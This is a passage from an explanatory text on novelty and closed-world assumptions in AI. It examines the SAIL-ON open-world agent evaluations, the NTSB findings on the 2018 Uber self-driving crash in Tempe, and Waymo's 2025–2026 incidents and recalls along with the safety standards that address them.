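Datalab detected reversed gravity in 44 per cent of trials but passed none of the tasks, so detection alone was not enough. DQN Adapt, which the evaluators had told about the change, did hardly any better, and an agent that fired at random passed 3 per cent. DQN Adapt had replaced a fixed policy with one that could learn, but it failed because it still relied on a trajectory planner supplied with the game. This software calculates how to aim the slingshot under normal conditions. The agent could learn to choose different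 targets, but it could not change the closed-world assumption built into the planner, whose calculations were wrong once gravity pointed up.

In the human results, noticing a change seemed to matter more when the change called for a very different shot. When the updraft became stronger and the player only had to hit a pig directly, people who missed the change did about as well as those who noticed it, because the correct aim had barely changed. When the updraft became a downdraft and the player had to roll an object, which required a very different shot, people who missed the change did significantly worse. In five of the 40 combinations of change and task, people who took longer to notice also passed fewer of the last two tasks. Weaker players may have been worse at both, and nearly everyone noticed most of the changes, which leaves few cases to compare. But the pattern makes sense, because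 players can get by without noticing a change until their old behaviour no longer roughly works. They then need to find out what has changed, or at least that something has.

### The programme's own conclusions

Holder and colleagues reached a similar view of the programme as a whole, writing that performance after a change "does not directly depend on accurate novelty detection". Some agents needed no adaptation because their methods never relied on the details that changed. For the others, looking for changes took effort away from playing well. Several teams also taught their agents to describe a change, but this did little to help them adapt to it. Detecting and describing changes, two of Senator's four steps, therefore mattered less than the original plan implied. Senator and Bryan Loyall, who led work on one of the agents, co-wrote the article, so it is an insiders' account, though it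 is more credible for being unflattering in places.

The result about description may depend on how an agent uses the description. A label such as "new object" is unlikely to improve the agent's next move. Loyall's agent, Coltrane, instead searches for the smallest revision of its own model that would explain its observations. It then plans with the revised model, so for an agent like this, describing a change is largely the same task as adapting to it.

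Another explanation involves the definition of novelty. SAIL-ON defined a novel situation as one that violates an agent's implicit or explicit assumptions. Pat Langley, one of Holder's co-authors, instead defines novelty as a transformation of the environment, which may affect space and time, structure, processes or constraints. Terrance Boult and colleagues proposed a framework that separates novelty in the world, in the agent's observations and in the agent's internal state. For example, a loaded die is novel in the world from the start, in the observations only after many rolls, and in the internal state only when the agent revises its estimate of the odds.

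The evaluators had to choose their changes without looking inside each agent, so some changes may not have violated any assumption that a particular agent relied on. For example, Boardwalk and Park Place might both turn the same new colour. Under SAIL-ON's definition, such a change is not novel for that agent, so the agent had nothing to detect or cope with. This probably explains part of the gap between detecting and winning, but nobody can tell how much without the list of changes.

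Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile as well as robust. An antifragile system adapts quickly to harmful events and becomes better at handling them, as the immune system does. SAIL-ON's trials could not show whether any agent had this quality. Each Monopoly trial contained only one change, and *NovPhy* returned every agent to its initial state before the next trial. The agent that won more often after some Monopoly changes may have done so because the new rules suited it, not because it had become better at dealing with change.

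### Strategies that never adapt

Testing strategies that cannot learn shows more clearly how much resilience alone can achieve. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, changed the rules of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for 30 fixed strategies. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing.

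They tried 20 changes to these payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect. When both players always received equal payoffs, every match ended in a tie. When betrayal gave the victim a higher payoff than the betrayer, the most cooperative strategies did best. The performance of 27 of the 30 strategies changed by a statistically significant amount at the 99 per cent level. The scores of the strategies that always cooperate or always defect ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65, where 0.5 is an even result.

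Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, was much steadier. Because it answers each defection with one of its own in the next round, its opponent can defect at most one more time than it does, so the two players finish almost level whatever the payoffs are. Its moves don't depend on the payoffs, so it makes no assumptions about them that a change could falsify.

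The same study tested ten poker strategies under five rule changes, such as swapping the players' cards just before they compare hands. The strategy with the highest average score after the changes chose its actions at random. It did well partly because it had no beliefs about the value of cards that a new rule could contradict. Its opponents were also weak. Six of the other nine strategies fold from the second betting round onwards if the opponent bets everything, which the random player sometimes does. Having no assumptions helps a player cope with rule changes only where it can succeed without knowing much. In *NovPhy*, the random agent passed no more than 6 per cent of the tasks under any change.

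Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict how an unseen change will affect a strategy without playing the games. Holder and colleagues report the same problem in SAIL-ON, where nobody found a clear way to measure in advance how hard a task would be. In Monopoly, for example, the agent won more often under representation changes labelled as harder, with 75.0 per cent of games won at the easy level, 78.1 at the medium level and 81.6 at the hard level.

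### Somebody designed every change

All the surprises in these tests came from a human-written generator. They were unknown to the agents and their builders, but the evaluators knew each one. Critics can object that such tests are still closed-world, because they are limited to what the test's designers thought of, even if they go beyond what the agent's designers thought of. Holder and colleagues concede much of this when they write that a task is truly open-world only if nobody has thought of it yet, even for a simulation.

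The tests also gave the agents help they would not get in the real world. Each trial contained exactly one change, which lasted to the end. The evaluators built the simulator so that changes would rarely crash an agent, and they checked beforehand that each agent could run. They periodically released changes from past evaluations so that teams could prepare for the next round. Kejriwal and Thomas write that the tests also depended on the teams' good faith, because a team could have programmed its agent to look for traces of a change in the software instead of in the game. In *NovPhy*, every changed task had a solution. By the final phase, the agent builders and the evaluators had agreed on a language for describing changes, so the general categories of change were no longer secret.

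A rule change can be an unknown unknown to an agent and its builders even if the evaluators planned it. A system in use must be able to handle things its own builders left out, and the firewall reproduced that condition. It made no difference to the agent whether someone in Los Angeles knew about the third die. Nobody can deliberately run an experiment on events that no one has thought of, and the evaluators had to know when and how the game changed to score detection and compare agents on the same change.

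This reply successfully defends what the tests measured. They provide real evidence that a program can cope with some changes its builders never modeled. Generalising the scores to the world is harder to defend, because they depend on which changes the evaluators chose. Averaged over the three levels of difficulty, the agent won 78 per cent of its games under representation changes, 75 per cent under attribute changes and 55 per cent under class changes. A test made up mostly of class changes would have made the same agent look far less capable. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for insect surveys had a similar limit, since it covered only future insects from the same mixture as the sample. They could at least take that sample from the stream itself, but nobody can sample changes that have not happened yet, so there is no correct mixture to test against.

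In Monopoly, an agent can also lose several games while it revises its model and still finish the trial with a high win rate, and the measure for the last tenth of the games excludes early losses. This is a reasonable way to study adaptation when losing does no harm. In a task where the first failure can kill someone, the agent may never get the chance to recover in later attempts.

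## The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

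The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It reported no fault, just as MYCIN gave no warning that its advice about cholera was bad.

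### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the central median, where there was no crosswalk. Her path crossed the space where two left-turn lanes were forming, the left through lane, and then the right lane, where the car was travelling at about 45 mph. When the car's radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the median and about 350 feet from the car. The table shows how the software labelled her from then on and the path it predicted for her.

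| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | staying still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | staying still |
| 3.9 | vehicle (unchanged) | along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | staying still |
| 2.5 | bicycle (unchanged) | along the left lane, beside the car |
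| 1.5 | other | staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its way |

According to the NTSB's record, the software's first label for the pedestrian came from radar and all the later ones came from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software never settled on "pedestrian". This does not fit the account in *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), which attributes the crash to conflicting sensor readings and says they agreed that a pedestrian was present only when it was too late.

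Darkness does not explain the crash well either. Herzberg is visible in the car's video only for the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video shows. In a police test, an officer driving the car could see a stand-in with a bicycle 637 feet before the point of impact.

### How a label became a path

The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted where the object would go in three steps:

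1. It gave the object a goal that depended on its label and location. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually have the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal.
2. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to generate possible paths.
3. If a path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or direction.

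Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history and treated the object as new. At 5.2 seconds, for instance, it had no earlier lidar positions for Herzberg and could not determine her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. The software was making a closed-world assumption about movement. It treated movement it had no record of as nonexistent, as Reiter's database did with flights.

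The discarded positions would have been useful. The NTSB's measurements imply that Herzberg covered about 10 feet in the first 1.7 seconds, or nearly 6 feet per second. At that pace she would have entered the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded her there. By then it was too late to stop gently, but 3.9 seconds before impact the car was still 243 feet away. A rough calculation suggests that it needed about 140 feet to stop within the software's braking limits, so the software could have waited to brake until a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped in time.

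*What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of who was responsible for the crash, attributes the wrong predictions to this loss of history. The NTSB's timeline suggests that the loss was only part of the cause. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept the label "bicycle" and could build up a new history, yet it still predicted that Herzberg would move along the left lane. The last chance to stop within the limits came during that second. The NTSB cautions that the predictions depended on many factors, but the software apparently gave more weight to the rule that bicycles follow their lane than to up to a second of sideways movement.

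The correct label alone would not have been enough. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk because, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It could still predict that a person would cross there, but only from their observed movement and only if it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian. Of the omissions listed for the holiday program, this is closest to a missing cause. The software had terms for pedestrians and for crossing paths, but no rule that people might choose to cross between crosswalks.

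It is less clear why the software never used the label "pedestrian". One passage of the NTSB's report suggests the reason was the lack of a crosswalk. Another states that the software could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would jaywalk, and attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software finally predicted a collision. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or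 swerve violently.

The delay made sense only if a real emergency would leave a second to spare or the operator would already be reacting. Having that second depended on the same predictions that had just failed, and the software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the software would apply the maximum permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The car had slowed to 39 mph by the time of impact, but mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

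A rough calculation suggests that if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its own braking limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The delay therefore mattered less than the earlier prediction errors, which had used up most of the time available to stop.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard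 car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### The operator as fallback

Uber's main fallback was the operator, who was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. Instead, she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

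Uber's design thus assumed that a person could stay alert while watching a machine that almost always drives correctly. But research on automation shows that people become worse at noticing a system's failures the more reliable it is. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the night of the crash she was looking down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

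Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although supervisors rarely checked the videos. During the same period, it stopped putting a second operator in each car.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drug use may have affected, and Arizona's weak oversight. The human-factors specialist Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inconsistent, because the NTSB had described the loss of vigilance as a predictable effect of so many uneventful trips. His objection is strong because, although the operator broke a clear rule, a fallback that depends on vigilance, which people are known to be bad at sustaining, was likely to fail with some operator eventually.

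### What Uber changed and what the NTSB recommended

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. By then it had changed the design in several ways:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
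- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked even if it could only make a collision less severe.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency.

Uber reran the crash data with software from September 2018. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This shows that the sensor data were good enough to prevent the crash. The rerun is weaker evidence that the new design was safe in general, because Uber's engineers already knew the case they were testing. The new software also included several changes and labelled her correctly, so the rerun does not show whether keeping the history would have been enough if the label had still been wrong.

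The NTSB's six recommendations concerned oversight and safety management rather than software. It asked the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to require companies testing self-driving cars to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, investigators learned that Arizona had collected no information from developers to monitor their safety. The NTSB asked the state to require companies applying for permits to explain how they would manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications before granting permits. It asked an association of motor-vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

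These measures could have exposed the weak supervision of operators. They might also have exposed the rule about changing labels if a reviewer had examined the software closely enough.

### Bad engineering or a flaw in labels?

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained them for such encounters using motorised dummies on a closed course. At the crash site, the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs telling pedestrians not to cross. In Dietterich's terms, jaywalking was inside the known universe but outside the modeled one, because Uber's software did not allow for it.

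This evidence supports the view that the crash resulted from ordinary bad engineering. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called it "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. He noted that about three quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 per cent happen between intersections. His figures show that Uber could have foreseen a person crossing there at night, but not that anyone had foreseen the less obvious part of the failure, in which the software repeatedly erased its record of a person's movement as it changed their label. But testers could have discovered this by walking a bicycle across a closed course in front of the car.

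The opposing view is that any design based on labels will fail in this way, because its list of categories and expected behaviours can never be complete. On this view, Uber's repair, which added jaywalking to a pedestrian's possible goals, only made the list one item longer. A list can also omit interactions between objects that the software labels correctly. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a later crash in which a car run by the company Cruise predicted paths for a pedestrian and a nearby Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility.

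A design with labels need not fail as Uber's did, even though the list can never be complete. The harm a wrong label does depends on how the software uses it. Keeping the tracking history helps with any moving object, including unlisted kinds, whereas the new jaywalking goal helps only with jaywalkers. Software could also slow the car when an object's label keeps changing, which is a sign that the object has not been identified. *Fast or Accurate?* similarly argues that self-driving cars need to reason about how inaccurate their own perception is. Labels remain useful because past movement alone cannot predict that a person standing at the kerb is about to step into the road.

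Predicting an object's path from its movement also makes a closed-world assumption, that the object will keep moving roughly as it has so far. A person who suddenly turns back violates this assumption, but engineers can foresee that and leave a margin for it. They could also have designed a test for a person walking a bicycle, but they cannot design one for an omission that nobody has thought of. The Tempe crash is strong evidence that a company can leave out something its own staff know about, but it is little evidence of how often cars will meet situations that nobody could have listed.

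## Waymo's road incidents and recalls of 2025 and 2026

One crash is weak evidence of how often self-driving cars meet situations that their designers left out. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much longer record. Its driverless taxis passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Over the next 16 months, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, blocked streets during a power cut, drove into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes.

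Waymo responded to most of these incidents with a recall, a company's formal notice to NHTSA that its vehicles have a safety defect. Because Waymo owns all its cars, the repair is usually new software or new limits on where and when the cars may drive.

| Date of incidents | Situation | What the cars did | Response | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2025 | School bus with its red lights flashing | Slowed or stopped, then drove past | Recall of 3,067 vehicles, 10 December 2025; federal query into the repair, 6 November 2026 | Recognised but mishandled |
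| 20 December 2025 | Power cut in San Francisco | Waited at dark traffic lights for a person's confirmation | Service pause and software update | New combination of familiar elements |
| 20 April 2026 | Flooded road with a 40 mph limit | Slowed, then drove on | Recall of 3,791 vehicles, 6 May 2026 | Recognised but mishandled |
| April and May 2026 | Freeway construction zones | Entered them 13 times | Recall of 3,871 vehicles, 17 June 2026 | Some zones not detected, others possibly recognised but mishandled |
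| 8 May 2026 | Police officer directing traffic by hand | Stopped, then moved off when the officer was out of sight | Recall of 4,488 vehicles, 19 November 2026 | New combination of familiar elements |
| October and November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Entered them and kept driving | California freeway ban, 11 November 2026; recall of 4,488 vehicles, 19 November | Unclear |
| 6 November 2026 | Police cars slowing all lanes of a freeway | Tried to pass | One of the incidents behind the California ban | Possibly missing from the vocabulary |

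The last column is an interpretation, since the public accounts describe what the cars did in more detail than how their software represents the road.

### Two rules about school buses

Texas law requires drivers to wait when a school bus stops for children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars did not always wait. The software had one rule to wait for a stopped school bus and another to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. These rules began to cause this problem after Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. With the new predictions, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, so it drove on to get out of the way.

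A car that had already stopped for the bus evidently had the vocabulary to describe the situation. The failure came from a conflict between two reasonable rules, as when Quakers are assumed to be pacifists, Republicans are assumed not to be, and Nixon is both. Unlike a logician, who can leave Nixon's pacifism undecided, a car has to choose whether to wait or go.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September 2025. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. By 17 November every car had software that prioritized waiting for the bus. The company counted 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

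School districts described a wider problem. Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta's public schools reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The new prediction method first appeared in a release dated 20 August, so any earlier case must have had a different cause.

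NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the repair. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus facing the other way and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

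The state of the signals was a known unknown for the software, and asking a person was a sensible way to resolve it. But the design assumed that the person would answer correctly, and this car drove on because a person had told it that the signals were off. The November repair could not prevent this error, because it changed what a car does when it might be blocking a bus.

NHTSA has since begun to examine whether the repair worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* dates the inquiry to 6 November 2026. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after the repair, while Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Both statements could be true if the cars kept passing buses during the winter and later changes reduced the problem. Some violations may also go uncited,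 because somebody has to record them and act on them.

### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

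Waymo's software already had a rule for dark traffic lights. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), it treats them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections on the day of the power cut. Sometimes, though, the cars send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

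A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a fallback can become overloaded. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each asks for help once every two hours on average. Ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day they receive about eight a minute. If the requests are independent, more than 20 arrive in only about one minute in 6,000, and the workers soon catch up.

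In a power cut, each moving car asks every 25 minutes instead. The fleet now sends 40 requests a minute, twice as many as the workers can answer. Cars that are waiting don't send new requests, so the backlog stops growing once the number of moving cars, m, satisfies

m / 25 = 20

This gives m = 500, which means half the fleet is standing still at any moment. Each request now takes 25 minutes to answer, up from seconds, because each car sends requests roughly five times as often.

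Waymo could hire enough workers to handle a power cut like this one, but it would still have to guess how many cars might need help at once in the next emergency. Designing a fallback for the average number of requests means assuming that the requests are mostly unrelated. A similar assumption about earthquakes did little harm in NET-VISA, but in San Francisco the power cut caused so many requests at once that they used up the available help.

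The example also leaves out that stopped cars can block moving ones. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, workers might have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for help in the next power cut, but other disasters could cause the same surge. In a press report carried by LexisNexis, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake might also damage the phone networks that carry the requests, in which case adding workers would not help.

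### Floods and the operational design domain

Waymo's flood recall began with an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit came to a flooded stretch it could not safely cross. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be impassable and slowed the car, but kept driving.

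The software had recognised the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo has not traced the error to an unfamiliar kind of flood. One possible explanation is that stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so the software had to weigh one hazard against the other.

On the same day, Waymo changed where and when its cars could drive. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developer intends it to work, which can include places, types of road, speeds, times of day and weather. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on SAE International's driving automation scale. According to the NTSB, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within its domain and, if something fails, must stop safely without relying on a person to take over.

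Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude faster roads from its cars' operating domain when and where the risk of flooding was raised. This made the cars less likely to encounter floodwater but did not change how they would respond to it. When it filed the recall, Waymo was still developing the part of the remedy that would change this response.

The interim repair depends on predicting where floods will occur. A burst water main can flood a road within the permitted domain on a sunny day. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Either the new limits failed to keep cars away from the water, or the floods were on slower streets that the limits did not cover.

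An operational design domain can also contain a closed-world assumption. If the developer excludes only the conditions it knows are a problem, the car treats every other condition in its area as one it can handle. Listing the permitted conditions instead is more cautious, but a permitted category such as "city streets in light rain" will still include many circumstances that nobody considered.

Narrowing the domain can still remove a known danger even if engineers don't understand every detail of the fault. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when students were being picked up and dropped off, which would have kept its cars away from most stopped school buses. Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had stopped or planned to. Narrowing the domain also makes the service unavailable at times or places where some people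 need it.

### Closed freeways and police signals

Waymo's freeway problems led to two recalls in 2026. The first, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), followed 13 entries into construction zones. In six of these, all in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp-closure signs that the software had not recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for work. Waymo says that in the Bay Area entries the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

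Waymo's software had a category for construction zones, but the category doesn't help if the software fails to detect the signs. In Phoenix, it treated a ramp as open because it had no record of a closure. This closed-world assumption is risky on the road because crews can close a ramp without the software registering it.

Waymo suspended freeway trips and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it detects that the car may be in one. The last change is a useful precaution because it doesn't require the software to identify a construction zone with certainty. The company began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, eight days after NHTSA received the first version of the recall report.

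The problem returned in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, summarising a later recall filing, reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one of them, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News, the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and noted they had continued after the company's corrections.

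Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes. It was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

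The California ban also followed an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Highway Patrol officers were conducting a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

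This incident is the most likely to involve a term missing from the software's vocabulary. The software can represent police cars, but it may have no term for a police car that closes a whole freeway by weaving across it. If so, it might treat the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake. The software may also have had the category and failed to apply it. The public accounts don't show which happened.

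Human drivers may not know what a traffic break is either. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by one after moving to California but slowing down anyway, because a police car swerving ahead with its lights on was a clear enough signal. McCarthy wanted MYCIN to have this kind of common sense, which lets a driver act safely without having a name for the situation.

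The other recall filed on 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, an officer waved a Waymo car to a stop at an intersection on 8 May 2026. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came from behind a large obstruction. A crash report reprinted in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* probably describes the same collision. It lists the location as Austin, a speed of 8 mph, and damage but no injuries.

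An officer's signal, passing cars and a blocked view were each familiar to the software, but their combination caused trouble. An order to stop remains in force until somebody cancels it, even if whoever gave it is temporarily out of sight. Default rules for the frame problem would preserve this kind of fact. The car apparently acted as if the order had ended when it lost sight of the officer, just as Uber's software in Tempe discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

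### Looking for hazards before and after release

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no part of a vehicle has broken. They come from gaps in the specification, the limits of sensors and software, or foreseeable misuse. Waymo's incidents fit this description because the cars were working normally when they passed the buses and entered the closed lanes.

The standard treats its four groups of scenarios differently:

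| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Keep the vehicle's behaviour safe | Change the design or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | May come to light during testing | Search for these and move them into the known groups |

Before release, developers specify what the vehicle should do and where it will operate. They then look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scenario that could start a dangerous response, such as glare that hides a traffic light. They change the design or narrow the operational design domain, then test whether the remaining risk from known hazards is acceptable.

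Finding unknown hazards requires a less directed search. Developers can drive long distances on varied roads, combine conditions at random in simulation or examine crashes that involved other vehicles. If a test reveals a problem, the scenario becomes known and they can work on a repair. They also have to argue that the risk from undiscovered hazards is low enough for release. After release, they continue the search through monitoring.

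UL 4600 puts more emphasis on the argument for safety. It requires a safety case and contains long lists of prompts about things developers might overlook, such as unusual road users, failed infrastructure and mistakes by remote workers. Developers must consider the relevant prompts and explain any they leave out. The lists make developers less likely to miss a hazard, but they can include only hazards somebody has already thought of.

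The standard therefore also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether claims in the safety case remain true after release. For example, a developer might claim that its cars almost never pass a stopped school bus, and set a maximum number of such passes per million miles. If the cars exceed that rate, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why.

Such an indicator can reveal a cause that nobody listed. Waymo's engineers found the conflict between the two school-bus rules while investigating a rise in the number of buses its cars passed. But somebody still has to choose what to measure, and an indicator for school buses would not have revealed that remote workers could be overwhelmed in a power cut.

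Monitoring reduces total risk more when the risk comes from a few common hazards than when it comes from many rare ones. Suppose a fleet encounters a dangerous situation once every million miles, and there are ten kinds of these situations, each occurring once every ten million miles. Over 100 million miles, the fleet would encounter each kind about ten times on average, and engineers who fixed every problem they saw would remove almost all the risk.

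In another version, there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once every billion miles. The fleet still has about 100 dangerous encounters in 100 million miles, but these involve only about 95 kinds. If engineers repair all 95 perfectly, the remaining 905 will still cause a dangerous encounter every 1.1 million miles. This persistence of more than 90 per cent of the original risk is the heavy-tailed problem that Koopman and Widen warned about.

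Waymo's recalls seem to reflect recurring problems in common situations rather than a long series of one-off surprises. School buses and road works are common, and the same problems came back after repairs. Once monitoring had found them, the difficulty was making a repair that worked across all the variations of a situation. A report can move "construction zone" into the known part of ISO 21448's table while leaving out the particular arrangement of cones that will mislead the software next time. However, the recalls are a biased sample of hazards, since common failures are the most likely to produce enough incidents for a recall.

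### Safer on average

Waymo also publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. In December 2025, NPR reported the company's figures for the cities where it operates, which showed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By November 2026, according to Potter, Waymo claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

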